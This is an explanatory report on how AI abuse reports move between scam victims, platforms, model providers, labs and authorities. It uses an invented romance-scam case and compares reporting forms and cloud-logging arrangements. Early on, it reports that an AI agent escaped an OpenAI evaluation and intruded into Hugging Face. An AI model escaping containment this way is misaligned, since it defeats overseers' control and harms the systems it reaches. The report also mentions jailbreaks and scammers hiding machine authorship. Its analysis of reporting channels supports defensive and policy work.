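# How Reports of AI Abuse Travel Between Users, Organizations, Providers and Labs

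## What is an AI abuse report, and who sends it to whom?

An AI abuse report is a notice that someone is using an AI system to harm people, break the law or break the rules of the company that supplies the system. The sender might be a man who has lost his savings to an AI-assisted romance scam, or an AI developer that has noticed a customer using its model to draft blackmail letters. The recipient is a person or organization that can act on the report, for example by closing an account or stopping a payment.

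A signal is any observation that could reveal abuse, and it becomes a report only when someone deliberately passes it on. Most signals probably never become reports. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. When someone asks about a possible scam, the question leaves a signal in OpenAI's logs, but it isn't a report because the person wanted advice and did not ask OpenAI to act against anyone.

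### The parties and what each can see

Four parties handle AI systems or are directly affected by them. Users are individuals who work with an AI system or encounter its output in a message or phone call, sometimes without knowing that it came from AI. Organizations are companies and public bodies that use AI or are attacked by someone using it. Labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models. Providers are companies that host or resell a lab's model or build products on it, and they often operate between the lab and the user. A provider's software accesses the model with an API key, a secret code used to charge usage to an account.

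Two outside groups also matter. Platforms are the services where abuse reaches its victims, such as social networks, messaging apps and banks. Authorities are the police, regulators and government security agencies.

A lab sees the prompts, its model's answers and the account used, but not what the customer does with the answers. A provider knows its own customers, while the lab whose model it uses may see only the provider's API key. A social network sees profiles, posts and messages. A scam victim sees messages from a friendly stranger and later finds the money gone from their account.

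*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" in tracing AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or browsing websites on someone's behalf. Whoever encounters a harmful agent can see what it does but not which company's model or which account is behind it. The model's vendor has logs that identify the account but don't show what the agent does in the outside world. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, from which an agent had escaped. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. The intrusion was an accident rather than abuse, since nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, but the two companies would have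 had the same problem with a deliberate attacker.

### One scam, from prompt to bank transfer

The romance scam below is invented, but nearly every detail comes from real cases. It is partly modeled on a Cambodian network, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. It also draws on *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam operations, most of them trafficking victims. All 34 insiders interviewed after the researchers added questions about AI reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers found interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, but the unanimous answer is still hard to dismiss.

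The victim is Martin, a retired surveyor in Ohio.

1. A worker in a scam compound opens a chatbot account through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. The worker asks for the life story of "Elena", who is in her thirties and runs a beauty business, and for the text of an advertisement. The lab now holds the prompts, the answers, the account details and a false location. Nobody has lost anything yet.

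2. The worker buys the advertisement on a social network, and Martin clicks on it. The network holds the advertiser's account, the payment for the ad and a record of the click. It has no idea where the text came from.

3. The link opens a chat with an automated receptionist, which the scammers have built with a small software company's chatbot service. That company is a provider. It holds the chat and its customer's details. The lab whose model drives the chatbot receives the same text, mixed in with the traffic of all the provider's other customers.

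4. "Elena" suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, for privacy. Gressel and colleagues heard that this is standard practice, and that it also takes the target out of reach of the social network's safeguards. The app's operator can see two phone numbers and the times of their messages. It cannot read them.

5. For five weeks the worker pastes Martin's messages into the chatbot and sends back the replies it drafts. Insiders described this as routine. The lab therefore holds much of a conversation that encryption hides from the messaging company. Taken singly, though, the requests look innocent. One stock prompt that scam managers handed out asked only for a Spanish translation in "a warm affectionate tone".

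6. A senior scammer takes over, directs Martin to a fake trading site and talks him into transferring $40,000. The bank holds the amount, the time and the receiving account. Martin holds the chat history, the site's address and a receipt. The lab learns of the payment only if one of the scammers mentions it in a prompt.

Martin will probably complain to the bank and perhaps to the police. He has no reason to write to a lab, since nothing on his phone suggests that a model wrote Elena's letters. The lab has little evidence beyond what the scammers typed. When OpenAI assessed the Cambodian dating network, it relied mainly on this text, which suggested that the scammers were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it could not check the figure.

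The scattering is partly deliberate. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that scammers try to move people through many services so that each service has only a limited view of the scheme. The pieces can be reassembled if someone passes them on. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that had probably been in touch with hundreds of targets, then sent traces of the operation to other companies and to authorities.

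### The map of flows

| Sender | Recipient | Usual content |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Bank, platform or police | Screenshots, profile names, payment details |
| User | Lab or provider | A harmful answer, or a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards |
| Attacked organization | Authority, lab or provider | Logs, times, technical traces of the intruder |
| Provider and lab | Each other | Suspicious customers, API keys and prompts |
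| Platform and lab | Each other | Accounts, phone numbers and links that belong to one operation |
| Lab | Other labs | Ways around safeguards, threats against models |
| Lab or platform | Police | Data about a suspect's account |
| Lab | Regulator | Formal notice of a serious incident |
| Authority | Organizations and the public | Warnings about a current scheme |

Some of these routes are heavily used. In March 2026, Meta gave the Royal Thai Police data on suspicious activity during a joint crackdown (Axios, *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts*, 2026). The FBI has warned the public about fake law firms that offered to recover scam victims' money and used ChatGPT to write much of their correspondence. Other routes are little used in practice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that the groups receiving reports about AI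 rarely share them with others who need them.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Reports go astray partly because people use the same words for different things. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term. They define it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without bad intent and before any harm has occurred. Suppose the model in Martin's case will write a threatening demand for money whenever the prompt calls it dialogue for a novel. That is a flaw even if the only person who has noticed is a student testing the model at home.

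An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as Martin's transfer. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability in the same words, but security specialists use that term, usually for software, while safety engineers speak of hazards.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Deliberate misuse counts, and so does financial loss. If harm was only plausible, as in a near miss, the event is an "AI hazard". If Martin had grown suspicious and walked away unhurt, the OECD would classify the attempt as a hazard, while under the wider definition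 it would be an incident because the scammers broke the lab's rules. The wider definition is more practical for abuse reporting because a lab can establish that a customer broke its rules long before it can establish that anybody lost money.

### What an indicator of compromise is

Much of what companies send one another about attacks consists of indicators of compromise. NIST's *Indicator of Compromise*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines these as technical traces suggesting that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have happened. The address of Martin's fake trading site would qualify, as would the network address of a computer that controls malicious software, or a file's fingerprint. A program computes this fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the file's contents, and every exact copy of the file produces the same one.

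Indicators are useful because the recipient can search for them. One company finds a malicious file, computes its fingerprint and sends that string to others, without having to send the file or explain the whole attack. The others scan their own machines for a match and set their security software to raise an alarm if the file turns up later. However, attackers can evade a match on a web address by registering a new one within minutes. Their habits change more slowly, and *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) notes that an attacker's methods can also serve as indicators if they are distinctive enough.

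In a report of AI abuse, the trace also has to appear in both the sender's and the recipient's records. A prompt is no use to a bank, which has no prompts to search. A link can work much better. In a scam that Meta and OpenAI disrupted together in 2025, the scammers had ChatGPT write a text message containing a link to a WhatsApp chat, so the same link could appear in a lab's logs and in a messaging company's records.

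### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the three activities in its title, which people in the field often speak of as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is a continuous exchange among labs, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is learning and prevention, so it can happen before or during an attack. It depends on trust, because companies will stop contributing if they fear that what they reveal will lead to a fine or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. The lead WhatsApp gave OpenAI is an example of information sharing.

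Incident reporting is one-way communication to a government body after an event that meets a given definition. A law or an agreement usually requires it, though a company may also report voluntarily. The reports are meant to show the authority what is going wrong across the industry. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, often with poor information. In Martin's case, the bank would try to recall the transfer while the lab shut down the scammers' accounts.

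The Forum's main practical warning is about rules that blur these activities. If sharing an early warning with peers triggers a legal duty to report, companies will share less. Very broad duties can also bring an authority too many trivial reports, and an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives. These worries are reasonable, but they come from the companies that would be subject to a broad duty.

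Martin's complaint does not fit the scheme well. It runs one way, like incident reporting, but he makes it voluntarily, and if it ever reached the lab, it would go to a company rather than an authority. The Forum's brief focuses on large-scale risks, such as biological and cyber misuse, and on what developers and governments should share about them, with no obvious place for a defrauded individual.

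### Why AI abuse is harder to report than ordinary hacking

When intruders break into a company's network, the company owns the affected machines, so it has logs and often a copy of the malicious file. Tracing the people responsible may still be very difficult, and Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers pose the same problem as agents. But the company can at least hand over technical evidence. In Martin's case, the tool never left the lab's computers, and he received only text.

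That text carries no dependable mark of the model that wrote it. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring one. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer generative AI to make their output detectable by machine, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply. For text, it calls for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) points out that passages of under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, don't need one. Chat messages are far shorter than that. Gressel and colleagues, for example, told the automated scammer they built for an experiment to write 10 to 30 words at a time.

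Longer texts are only slightly easier to identify as AI-generated. The code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists, according to the law firm PLMJ. Tools that try to recognize AI output after someone has stripped its marks remain optional because the drafters judged them too immature, according to Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI has also seen scammers try to hide their use of AI by telling ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing.

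Martin also has to work out whom to tell. When a thief uses someone's credit card, the victim is a customer of the bank that issued it, and the bank can look up the account. Martin may never have used the lab's products, cannot name the scammer's account, and would have to guess which lab to write to. Even if he guessed correctly, the lab would have to look for one conversation among a vast number, and Chocron and colleagues find that vendors currently have no efficient way to locate it from an outside report. If the scammers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no lab would have any logs to search.

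Investigators can still trace an agent to an account by combining platform records, network logs and payment trails, with court orders where necessary. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases but object that it is too slow. Each case needs its own investigation across several organizations, while one operator can run many agents at once.

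## Where can people report AI abuse, and do the forms work?

Longpre and colleagues have compiled a directory of 15 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by labs, security agencies and public databases. Most of them suit a user who has just received a harmful answer, or a researcher who can reproduce a model's misbehavior. Martin, the scam victim in the earlier example, is neither. His bank, the social network and the police fit his case best, and all three channels existed before chatbots.

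### Flags and forms for users

The simplest channel is a button inside the product. In ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down icon under an answer, selects an issue and chooses "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI offers similar menus for advertisements, conversations shared by link, and GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that users build and publish. Since the user flags a particular answer, OpenAI can presumably tell which conversation it came from, and the user has little to explain. But the button works only for content on OpenAI's own service.

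For other cases there is a web form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, which covers illegal content and breaches of the company's policies. OpenAI wants a direct link to the content where one exists. It asks people who believe the content is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, to name the law. It also warns that it may be unable to act on a report with too little information. Reporters don't have to sign in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

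OpenAI's staff first check reported content against the company's own terms. If they find no breach but the reporter has alleged that something is illegal, they then consider the law. OpenAI describes this procedure in its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, published under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. The company may respond with a warning, block a search result or close an account, among other measures.

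Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has several routes for reports. It asks people to email safety problems "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue", and elsewhere says its user-safety inbox is for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses from Claude". Anthropic's *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* describes a separate form for material that someone has shared from Claude.

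The French lab Mistral accepts reports of anything illegal, harmful or against its usage policy. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, people who report content give the company the right to access it, "including your input and output". This condition makes sense for a user complaining about an answer, but it hardly applies to a victim who never entered a prompt.

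### Bug bounties and coordinators for researchers

A bug bounty program pays outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. OpenAI runs one through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs, and Anthropic uses a competitor, HackerOne. Google runs its own. These programs mainly cover security problems, such as a way to extract private data or take control of a model with a hidden instruction. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its program, and it directs complaints about content to other channels.

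Anthropic also has a public form for security vulnerabilities, but its bounty programs on HackerOne are private. Another form takes reports of universal jailbreaks, which reliably get around a model's safeguards across many harmful questions. Anthropic limits this form to jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. A researcher who found a reliable way to make Claude write fraudulent investment pitches would have to use the safety email instead.

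Longpre and colleagues found that bounty programs often exclude misuse. This makes some sense, because a chatbot that translates affectionate messages for a scammer may be working as its engineers intended, with no bug for a security team to fix.

When a flaw affects several companies, a researcher can report it to a coordinator, an organization that passes the report to those companies and helps arrange when to publish it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software for decades, and also accepts reports about AI-related software. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes reports of security incidents from organizations, especially government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, collects reports of attacks on AI systems through a project called ATLAS.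 All three accept cases involving any vendor's product, but none is set up to handle consumer fraud.

### Public databases and police portals

Public databases record what has gone wrong so that researchers and policymakers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so a private loss like Martin's would probably need press coverage first. AIAAIC, a repository run by independent researchers, records controversies as well as incidents, while the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. These databases can make a problem visible, but they can't close an account or recover money.

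Police and consumer portals are organized around the victim's loss, so a victim can describe the payment, the website and the scammer's supposed identity without knowing what software wrote the messages. Victims in the United States can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and a report with the Federal Trade Commission, and those in Canada can report to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The Federal Trade Commission does not resolve individual complaints, but it enters them in a database that police forces and other agencies can search.

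### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve of the most prominent systems, using copies of the forms from July 2025 to January 2026. Four belong to labs (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google) and three to the security organizations CERT, CISA and MITRE. The rest are the three public databases, Mozilla's AI bug bounty platform, 0DIN, and the OECD's reporting framework. The OECD framework isn't a form the public can fill in, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

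The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The largest group was 14 academics, followed by nine people from AI developers. The others came from bug bounty companies, incident databases, coordinators, safety groups and policy organizations. The list includes no bank, police force or fraud victims' group, so the survey is a better guide to what researchers and labs need from a form than to what victims need.

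Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously. Nine have a way to make reported problems public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations. The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE's, has 53. The table shows eight of the systems.

| Form | Accepts | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
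|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes | No |
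| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
| AIID | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the four lab forms, only OpenAI's Report Content form is designed for general users. It is also the only one of the twelve systems with no anonymous reporting, no coordination and no route to publication, so the public has worse channels than security researchers do. These omissions may be partly deliberate, since complaints about content can contain private conversations, and OpenAI promises to keep them confidential.

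The "yes" entries on coordination mean only that an organization has a process for sharing reports. The researchers found little evidence that labs actually share them with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect both.

From the comparison and the interviews, Longpre and colleagues drew five design problems:

1. Reporters can't find the right channel or tell what will happen next. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even fewer knew of CERT, CISA or MITRE.

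2. The scope of each form is unclear, and organizations classify problems differently. One may sort reports by the harm done and another by the attacker's technique, so a report written for one does not translate easily for the other.

3. Forms collect very different information and often omit what the recipient needs for triage, the sorting of reports by urgency and credibility. Reporters want short forms, while recipients want detail.

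4. Because organizations rarely pass reports on, someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to fill in five forms, and the companies they skip may never hear of it.

5. Most forms give no guidance on material that is illegal even to possess. A person who attaches child sexual abuse material as evidence could commit an offense by doing so, whatever their motives. Of the twelve systems, only AIID's includes guidance on this.

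The researchers went on to build a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several recipients.

### Why the model's name is not enough

If someone reported only that Claude helped a stranger write a blackmail letter, Anthropic would not know which model or product to investigate. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that "Claude" can mean several families of models, each with several versions, some with special modes such as extended thinking. People may reach the same model through Anthropic's website, through software connected with an API key, or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor.

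The model version matters because engineers have to reproduce the problem. If they test a newer model that no longer has the weakness, they may dismiss an accurate report. The access route affects which safeguards were in place, since a provider can add its own instructions and filters. It may also determine whether the lab or the provider knows who the customer is. Location affects which laws apply. Developers asked for a field giving the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the DSA.

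Most of the forms in the survey have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. Developers also wanted a reliable way to identify the particular conversation. Although this is the detail a victim is least likely to have, it may be the most useful one for abuse reports, because the lab has to find one account among millions rather than repair a model.

Recipients also want to know whether a reporter has already published the problem or is about to, because once a jailbreak is on social media, a lab has much less time before others copy it. Only the CERT and Google forms have a field for this information.

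### How good are ordinary users' reports?

A lab might expect a public form to bring in vague complaints that staff would have to read but couldn't use. The best evidence on this comes from research on bias in image generators, not fraud. Before designing their reporting system, Deng, Wang and colleagues (*WeAudit*, 2025) watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful results in a program that turns text into pictures. Ten had never used such a program. All 11 struggled to explain which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong. Four asked the researchers what information would be useful.

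The researchers then built a reporting page with more specific questions. Users had to describe what they observed, explain why it could be harmful and to whom, and say how the picture would look if the problem were fixed. Over three weeks, 45 students at a US university used the page to examine Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and submitted 164 reports. One student reported that pictures of "Pakistani people" were of much lower quality than pictures of "Indian people", and that this was unfair to people like themselves.

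Next, 84 paid online workers assessed the reports. On average, 80.35% of them agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the result harmful. This measures whether a report made sense, which is a lower bar than whether it was correct or important. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret, and low agreement usually came from ambiguous writing rather than disagreement about the harm. The whole research team understood a few reports that most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters came from minority groups with few members among the workers, so a lab that ranked reports by majority vote could miss real problems.

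Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry also looked at the results and found the reports useful. One said they had learned a great deal from skimming the reports. Thirty-one of the 45 students said the page's structure had helped them express their thoughts.

This is decent evidence for asking specific questions, although the researchers did not compare the page directly with a plain text box. It is weaker evidence about fraud reports. The students had a short introduction, worked examples and 40 minutes to experiment, and they took more than 12 minutes on average to submit a first report. They could also rerun a prompt to check a result, whereas a scam victim sees only the finished messages and can't repeat anything.

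### Many of the people harmed are not users

Forms built around a user's own conversation are a problem because the people harmed are usually not users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents from AIID and AIAAIC and found that most harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 cases, including faking executives' voices and faces to defraud their companies and making pornographic images of people without their knowledge.

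Two of the researchers read the incidents and classified each by who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst case. They warn that news coverage favors sensational subjects such as deepfakes, so the proportions they found may not match how often each kind of incident occurs. A workplace scam that the victim is too embarrassed to report is unlikely to appear in either database.

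An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite, that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which lets one person produce text, images or voices aimed at somebody else. This explanation is plausible and fits the fraud cases well. It also means that a lab that gets reports mainly from its own users will hear a lot about false or offensive answers and much less about the people its customers have cheated.

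### Martin tries the labs

Martin has no account with any lab and no idea which model the scammers used, so he decides to write to all of them.

He can open OpenAI's form without signing in, but he has no link to the offending conversation because it is in an account he can't see. He can only paste in Elena's messages, which OpenAI has no efficient way to search for. If the scammers had published their trading site with ChatGPT Sites, which has no reporting button of its own, he could use the form to give OpenAI the site's address, and OpenAI could find the material directly.

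Even if the scammers built the site elsewhere, reporting its address might help. OpenAI says that staff may review reported domains and apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources. Someone who later asks ChatGPT about the trading site might then get a better answer.

Martin can also email Anthropic, but he never saw a prompt, so he can't provide enough detail to replicate the issue. The company's form for shared content is no help without a shared conversation. Google's bug bounty program is the wrong place for a scam complaint. The public can report illegal content to Google through a separate route, but Martin would still have to connect Elena's messages with a Google product. He would face the same difficulty with Mistral's form, which covers harmful content in general.

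Lacking an account is therefore a smaller obstacle than lacking evidence that a lab can match to its records. Martin's evidence is more useful to the social network, which can look up the advertiser, and to the messaging company, which can look up the phone number. They may then contact a lab, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI.

An organization that helps many victims could also approach a lab on their behalf. OpenAI accepts reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations that hold this status by agreement or under the law and identify themselves with their organization's email address. But OpenAI says in *The UK Online Safety Act* that it reviews their material against its policies like any other report. The status doesn't give a fraud charity access to the logs, and the charity would still need to give OpenAI something to search for.

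### Response times and outcomes

People who use OpenAI's form should receive an acknowledgment. On the form, OpenAI promises to notify the "content owner" if it takes action, but in a fraud case that might be the scammer. In *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, the company says it will also tell reporters about any enforcement "as appropriate" and aims to review reports as quickly as possible. For the UK, it aims to finish most reviews within 10 business days. Even there, it follows up only if it needs more information or has something to add, so a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether OpenAI rejected the report or acted on it.

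The only outside test of the form with published results was small and did not involve fraud. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. Researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers separately and watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one reply, after seven days, which didn't say which report it was about, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

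OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without replying. It may also have treated all 20 as a single complaint, since they came from one account in one day. But the test shows that people who file a report can't count on an acknowledgment, and the one reply that arrived would have told a worried parent very little.

The most detailed official figures exist because of EU law. OpenAI publishes spreadsheets with the number of notices it received from people in the EU and the median time it took to act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median for a broad category of complaint is the median of its subcategories' medians, not weighted by volume. This method can hide long waits. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices and a median of 200 hours, and the only two others had a handful of notices each and a median of one hour, the category's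 published median would be one hour, even though about half of all the notices took at least 200 hours.

The spreadsheets also count each notice under the category the reporter chose, even if OpenAI later finds a different kind of violation. When staff find no violation, they close the report without further action. That is reasonable for a single item of content, but a scam message can look harmless until someone compares it with many others.

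Anthropic has also published EU spreadsheets. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and Anthropic's own detection as the two pillars of its system. OpenAI may publish more data, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

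Much less data is available outside Europe. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide counts of government requests for user data and of the company's 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, but no count of abuse reports from the public. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, but that total covers many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and doesn't show how often an outside report led to a ban. Neither company appears to publish how many fraud victims write to it worldwide, how long they wait, or how many of their reports lead it to an account.

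## What happens when the abuser reaches the model through another company?

The automated receptionist that first talked to Martin ran on a model that a small software company rented from a lab. In such an arrangement, the lab may have the whole conversation but know only the software company's name. If the software company rents the model through a cloud service, the lab may not even have the conversation.

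### The route from Martin's phone to the model

1. Martin types a message into the chat window. The software company, which is the provider here, has a record of his session and knows which of its customers set up the receptionist. That customer is one of the scammers, who signed up with an email address and a payment card, both possibly false.

2. The provider's server adds its own instructions to Martin's message and sends everything onward with an API key. The key identifies the provider and nobody else. Unless the provider deliberately attaches an identifier, Martin and the scammer both drop out of the record at this point.

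3. The request may pass through a reseller or a gateway, a company that offers many labs' models through one account. The gateway knows the provider as its customer, and it usually contacts the lab with credentials of its own.

4. The request reaches a server that runs the model. Sometimes the lab operates this server. Sometimes a cloud host such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google does, and then the host has the text and the billing account.

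To find the scammer, an investigator has to trace the route back and get an answer from every company on it. Only the software company can link the receptionist to a customer.

### Identifiers for end users

OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string of up to 128 characters that identifies one end user. It advises them to hash the user's email address or internal ID. Like the file fingerprints described earlier, the hash stands in for the original without revealing it. OpenAI can then see that, say, forty suspicious requests came from one user, but only the developer can look up who that user is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

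Developers have their own reason to use the identifiers. If an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to the model. With identifiers, it can block one user instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar rule for suspected hacking, under which OpenAI may suspend a single user after human review and warnings.

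But the identifiers are optional, and a determined abuser can get around them. OpenAI warns developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account. Criminals who write their own software fill in the identifier field themselves, so they can invent a new "user" for every request.

The identifier can also point to the wrong person. In the receptionist's chat, the end user is Martin, the victim. If the provider follows OpenAI's instructions literally, it sends a hash of Martin's session, and a block would shut him out while the scammer kept using their account to chat with other men. A provider that sells chatbots to businesses would need to identify the business customer as well as the visitor.

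OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to models from many labs, adds another layer between the user and the lab. It accepts a user identifier from the developer, uses it to create its own hashed identity before contacting the lab, and never forwards the original. Hashing protects users' privacy, but a lab that wanted to ask about a particular user would presumably need OpenRouter's help to find the right developer. If the developer sends no identifier, all of its users share one identity, so a block that one of them triggers can affect them all.

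Microsoft has offered a related feature for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service. Developers include a random-looking user number in each request, and Microsoft gives them a report on users who may be abusive. The feature is separate from Microsoft's own abuse monitoring. It could help an honest software company discover a scammer among its customers, but OpenAI wouldn't hear about the scammer unless the company chose to report them.

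### Who looks for abuse on a cloud service?

The same model can come with quite different monitoring depending on where the customer rents it.

| Route to the model | Who operates it | Who looks for abuse | Does the lab get the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
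| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | No |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Generally no, but unclear for the most capable models |

Foundry, the Azure service for renting models, has two opposite arrangements. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft's software looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review, first by another AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Anyone reporting abuse of these models should therefore contact Microsoft, which has a separate portal for such reports.

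Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude service even when it runs on Microsoft's servers. Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, but Anthropic reviews it. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact information and usage volume. A victim who knew only that a scam ran "on Azure" couldn't tell which company had the evidence.

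Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for up to 30 days. Software examines this traffic, and AWS staff may read what the software flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. AWS doesn't share any of this text with the labs.

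Until recently, AWS's documentation required customers to share their data with the model provider before they could use Fable 5. The current version, *Data retention*, calls the data-sharing setting "legacy" and states that AWS does not share content with model providers today. Anyone tracing an attack through Bedrock now depends on AWS to notice it or search for it.

Google's logging rules depend on the model and the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days if its software detects suspicious activity, but customers with a negotiated master agreement, presumably mostly large ones, are exempt by default. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

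Google's and Anthropic's documentation conflict on whether Anthropic gets the logs for Fable 5. Google tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says retained data stays in Google's cloud. One of the pages may be out of date, but for now a company that wants to report a suspicious customer can't be sure whether Anthropic could look up the conversation.

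### What the contracts require

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic has no technical access to customers' inputs or outputs when they use Claude through Bedrock or Google's service. The exception is "Covered Models", Anthropic's label for models it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. Customers who use these models agree that Anthropic may retain and review their data. However, AWS does not currently send Anthropic these inputs and outputs from Bedrock.

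Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also requires resellers to impose equivalent obligations on their own customers and to give Google rights it can enforce directly against those customers. The 30-day storage and review then apply no matter how many sales contracts separate Google from the user.

These terms give the host or the lab a right to look for abuse, but neither document requires a cloud host or reseller to forward an abuse report to the lab. If a fraud charity wrote to a Google reseller about a scam that used Claude, the reseller could close the customer's account without ever telling Anthropic.

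### Zero data retention

Some customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR). The company running the model still analyzes prompts and responses as they pass through but then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

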